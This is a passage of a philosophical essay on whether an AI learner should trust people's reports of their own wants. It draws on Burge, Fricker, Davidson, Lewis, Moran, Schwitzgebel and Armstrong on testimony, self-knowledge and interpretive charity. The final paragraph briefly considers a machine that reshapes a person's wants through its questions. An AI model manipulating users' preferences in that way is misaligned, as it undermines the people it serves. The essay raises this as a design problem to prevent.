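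Graham's last objection is to the supposed duty to inform others. He agrees that a person's reason should lead her to the truth whether or not it suits her. Someone who believes in a spouse's fidelity against all the evidence is irrational in one respect, even if the belief makes her happier. But he argues it doesn't follow that her reason also has the function of giving other people the truth. Telling is an action, and we judge actions by practical reasons. Graham borrows David Owens's example of a woman who naps because she wants rest more than fresh air. She is not irrational in any respect, and the same may be true of someone who lies for a good reason.

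Burge's defenders could reply that a statement, unlike a nap, expresses a belief, and beliefs should be true. Graham considers this and answers that the speaker still chooses to make the statement. That seems right in Ruth's case, since inventing a walnut allergy was an efficient way to get the cake she wanted.

Even if Burge's argument worked, it would not give a learner the probability that a report is true. Graham explains that on Burge's account, a listener who unknowingly meets a habitual liar is still entitled to believe her, because he has done nothing wrong in doing so. A listener can therefore be blameless in believing a speaker whose reports are always false.

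### Fricker's charge of gullibility

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the blanket right to believe what others say "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who knows what an assertion is also knows that speakers can lie or be mistaken, and that on some subjects they often are. If a significant share of a group's members lack some feature, we shouldn't assume that another member has it just because it belongs to the group.

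Fricker agrees with Coady that nobody can verify testimony as a whole from scratch, but she thinks nobody needs to. A listener only needs grounds to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion, and he can use everything else he knows to find them. Fricker considers a speaker trustworthy about a statement if the speaker makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter, meaning that if the speaker sincerely said it, it would be true.

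To judge whether a speaker is sincere and competent, the listener works out why she said what she did, which requires at least a rough theory of her beliefs and motives. He must also watch throughout for signs that something is wrong. But he may assume she is sincere unless he notices signs of deceit, and he may assume she is competent on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as familiar objects in front of them, what they had for breakfast, where they work, and their own tastes. On other subjects, he needs to know something about her before he believes her.

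Fricker would trust Ruth's report that she likes lemon cake almost as readily as Burge would. But Fricker, unlike Burge, thinks the listener must watch for signs of untrustworthiness, and she believes that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner. The experiments on lie detection count against relying on manner, because believing everyone works better when lies are rare. Her advice to look for an explanation of what the speaker says is more useful, since the bakery's price list shows the baker's motive even if his face doesn't. She also notes that people check more carefully when a mistake would be serious, as the assistant did when it paid for a tasting before ordering the wedding cake.

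Fricker includes tastes in her list because it is common sense that people are nearly always right about them. Anyone building a learner that relies on this needs to know why people would be such good judges of themselves.

### A speaker's authority over her own mind

We presume that people are right when they tell us what they themselves believe, want or intend, but we don't presume the same when they tell us about someone else's mind. Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority. If Ruth says that she wants tea, for example, it would be odd to ask how she knows.

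Davidson (1984), in *First Person Authority*, traced the difference in authority between speaker and listener about the speaker's thoughts to language. A listener has to work out what a speaker's words mean before he can learn from them what she thinks, a difficult inference that she doesn't have to make. She can still be wrong about what her own words mean, because their meaning depends partly on the clues she has given her listeners, so her authority is not infallible.

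Davidson's account explains less than a learner needs. It starts from a speaker who holds a sentence true and explains why she, unlike her listener, normally knows which belief the sentence expresses. That gives Ruth authority over what she means by "I want the lemon one", but it doesn't show that she is right about wanting it. The account therefore supports the condition of shared meaning more than the condition of accuracy.

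Richard Moran gave a different explanation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When a friend asks Ruth whether she wants the lemon cake, she usually thinks about the cake rather than searching her mind for a desire, and she makes up her mind by answering. Her authority is like that of someone announcing a decision. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts an analyst's evidence that she has some attitude but can't endorse the attitude herself, so she knows about it only as she might know about a stranger's.

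Moran's account covers wants that respond to reasons, but not cravings. Joan can decide that she wants to quit smoking and report this with authority, so "I want to quit" is partly a commitment. But she discovers the pull of nearby cigarettes the same way an observer would. If she goes on smoking, she may have reported her mind correctly but failed to live up to her commitment. The learner that modelled temptation inferred the same explanation.

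Eric Schwitzgebel trusts self-knowledge much less. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience, even after careful reflection. For instance, they disagree about how much of what they see looks clear at any one moment. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely examines his feelings and finds no anger, but she is right, because she can judge his mood from his face better than he can by introspection.

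Schwitzgebel's argument concerns experience, so it casts more doubt on "I'm not annoyed" than on "I want lemon". In *Self-Ignorance* (2012) he accepts that people know their trivial attitudes fairly well, such as which flavour of ice cream they prefer, but thinks they know much less about their values and character. If he is right, default trust is most justified for preferences between cakes and least justified for values and character, where misunderstanding a person would do her the most harm.

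All of these accounts support Ruth's authority over what she wants now, at least when the want is simple or she has just made up her mind. They don't support the same authority over what she would enjoy, because that is a prediction. Deciding to spend a week in the mountains doesn't settle whether she will like it, and other people may predict that more accurately than she can. Gilbert and colleagues found in 2009 that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the man than from his photograph and profile.

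A speaker knows her own aims better than she knows the other influences on her actions. If she says she bought the cake to cheer up a colleague, she is reporting an aim she set herself, and she is well placed to know it. She has no such advantage in knowing what else influenced her. The shoppers, for example, overlooked the effect of the stockings' position on their choices. A learner should therefore use a different ε for each kind of report, with the smallest for reports of present wants.

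### Interpretive charity

A more ambitious defence holds that without some default trust we couldn't understand people at all. Davidson asked how someone could learn to understand a speaker of an entirely unknown language. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that he thought such an interpreter could tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. But the interpreter can't find out what the sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or find out what she believes without knowing what the sentence means.

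Davidson broke the circle with the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly right about the world around her. Suppose she accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry. A charitable interpreter concludes that the sentence means "It is raining". Without charity, it could equally mean "It is dry", said by someone who is always wrong about the weather. The wrong translation and the wrong beliefs would cancel, as the two sign changes do in the reversed pair.

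In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis held that an interpreter should attribute to a person roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have if we had lived his life, see his actions as sensible in light of them, and treat him as following a convention of truthfulness when he speaks. In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis argued that a population uses a particular language because its members share a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. They try to say only what is true in that language, and they tend to believe what others say in it. Without a regularity like this, nothing would connect their sentences with one set of meanings rather than another.

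Fricker accepts a modest version of this. If people lied often enough, listeners would stop responding to words in the usual way, and the language would fall out of use or its words would change meaning. But she thinks a language could survive a lot of lying, and that the argument sets no limit on how often any one person lies. She also grants that a person must tend to be mostly right about some core of observable conditions around her, or we couldn't say she has beliefs about them at all. Ruth's own tastes are not part of that core.

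The principle of charity, which assumes that most of what people say is true, gives little support to their reports about what they want. Suppose one statement in fifty is about the speaker's own wants. If all of those were false and everything else were true, 98% of statements would still be true, and an interpreter could still easily learn most of the language.

A better argument for default trust is that words such as "want" and "prefer" must themselves sometimes be used truthfully to mean what they do. If everyone said "I want that" about the things they avoided, an interpreter would translate the phrase as "I don't want that", and their reports would be true. This makes it hard to describe a community whose members are always wrong about their wants. But it doesn't show that any one person's reports are reliable, because other people's use fixes the meaning of "want" even if that person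 is always wrong about their own wants.

The argument also assumes that the interpreter can tell what people want without relying on their words. Suppose Ruth takes lemon cake over chocolate and says "I blick lemon" in a language the interpreter is still learning. He has worked out every word except "blick", which means either "prefer" or "like less".

| What "I blick lemon" means | What Ruth wants | How she chooses | Her report |
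|---|---|---|---|
| I prefer lemon | Lemon | Takes what she wants | True |
| I like lemon less | Chocolate | Takes what she doesn't want | True |
| I prefer lemon | Chocolate | Takes what she doesn't want | False |
| I like lemon less | Lemon | Takes what she wants | False |

If the interpreter assumes only that her report is true, two explanations remain, and they attribute opposite wants to her. He can rule out the one in which she wants chocolate by also assuming that people mostly choose what they want, which is Lewis's principle about sensible action. An English dictionary would not let him drop this assumption, because its compilers also relied on it when they recorded how people use "prefer".

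Lewis's other principle, that people desire roughly what we would desire in their place, also helps fix the meaning of "prefer". If nearly everyone wants food and warmth, the interpreter can learn the word from those cases. But the principle can conflict with trust in what people say about their desires. It would encourage a listener to doubt Sam when he says he loves meetings, even though a learner most needs to hear about wants it would not have guessed.

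### Three grounds for the assumption

A designer could defend default trust in people's reports about their wants by claiming that the reports are usually true, that nobody could interpret them without assuming so, or that this assumption is part of what we mean by a person's wants. Each claim can be used to answer objections that the other two can't.

The claim that reports are usually true is the best answer to the charge of gullibility. It makes trust depend on evidence, so a learner can trust Ruth about cake, trust job applicants less and ignore the baker. But no amount of evidence rules out the reversed pair. Fricker would appeal to common sense about people, and that would satisfy most listeners. But common sense comes from people who already interpret each other by assuming that people mostly say what they want and act on it, so it can't independently support that assumption.

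The claim about interpretation is a reply to a sceptic who demands proof that words are connected to wants at all. He has to use words with settled meanings to make his demand, and if Davidson and Lewis are right, those meanings depend on people mostly speaking the truth. But this defence doesn't help with someone who only doubts what Ruth says about her values, since words would keep their meanings even if she were mistaken.

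A machine could also try to predict people without interpreting them. Fricker describes a listener who treats speakers as barometers, looking for correlations between the sounds they make and events in the world without regarding them as agents. She doubts that this would succeed with human speech, but a good enough predictor would not need to work out what people want. Armstrong notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it. We treat people as having preferences for a different purpose, to find out what would satisfy them. Armstrong imagines an AI that predicts human behaviour perfectly and still concludes that people are fully rational, and he comments, "It would not be wrong." Charity is therefore required only of a listener who already wants to understand people as people understand each other.

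Armstrong's ground for default trust is that such assumptions partly define a person's values. This directly answers the objection from the reversed pair, because on this view there is no hidden reward function for Ruth's reports to be the opposite of. Ruth can still be wrong about what she wants, because the definition is only partial. Her regrets, her emotions and the stories she tells about herself also count, so a single report can be false when judged against the rest.

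The definition has to be a good one, though. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers applying machine learning to a large number of statements about values, along with statements about which of those are reliable. He asks whether we would be comfortable defining human values as the output. He thinks this definition would be of some use but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases. Because people's values are inconsistent, choosing a procedure is also partly a choice of values, and appealing to the definition can't justify that choice.

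A definition also doesn't establish how far to trust one remark. Fricker makes this point against a related view, on which the rules for attributing beliefs and sincerity help to define those concepts. She accepts that such rules may exist, but says they apply to an ideal interpreter who has all the evidence about a person. Only facts about how often people are right can justify the trust of a listener who has one remark and a few clues. Similarly, a learner can treat an error rate ε below ½ as part of the definition of wants, but it needs evidence to choose between 0.1, which makes a few agreeing reports nearly conclusive, and 0.4, which makes them weak evidence.

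The definition also makes it harder to object to a machine that talks Ruth into regretting cake through its questions. If her reports define what she wants, the machine has changed her wants, whereas on the other two grounds we can still say it has misread them. A designer who relies on the definition therefore has to specify which reports count, for instance by excluding those the machine has influenced.
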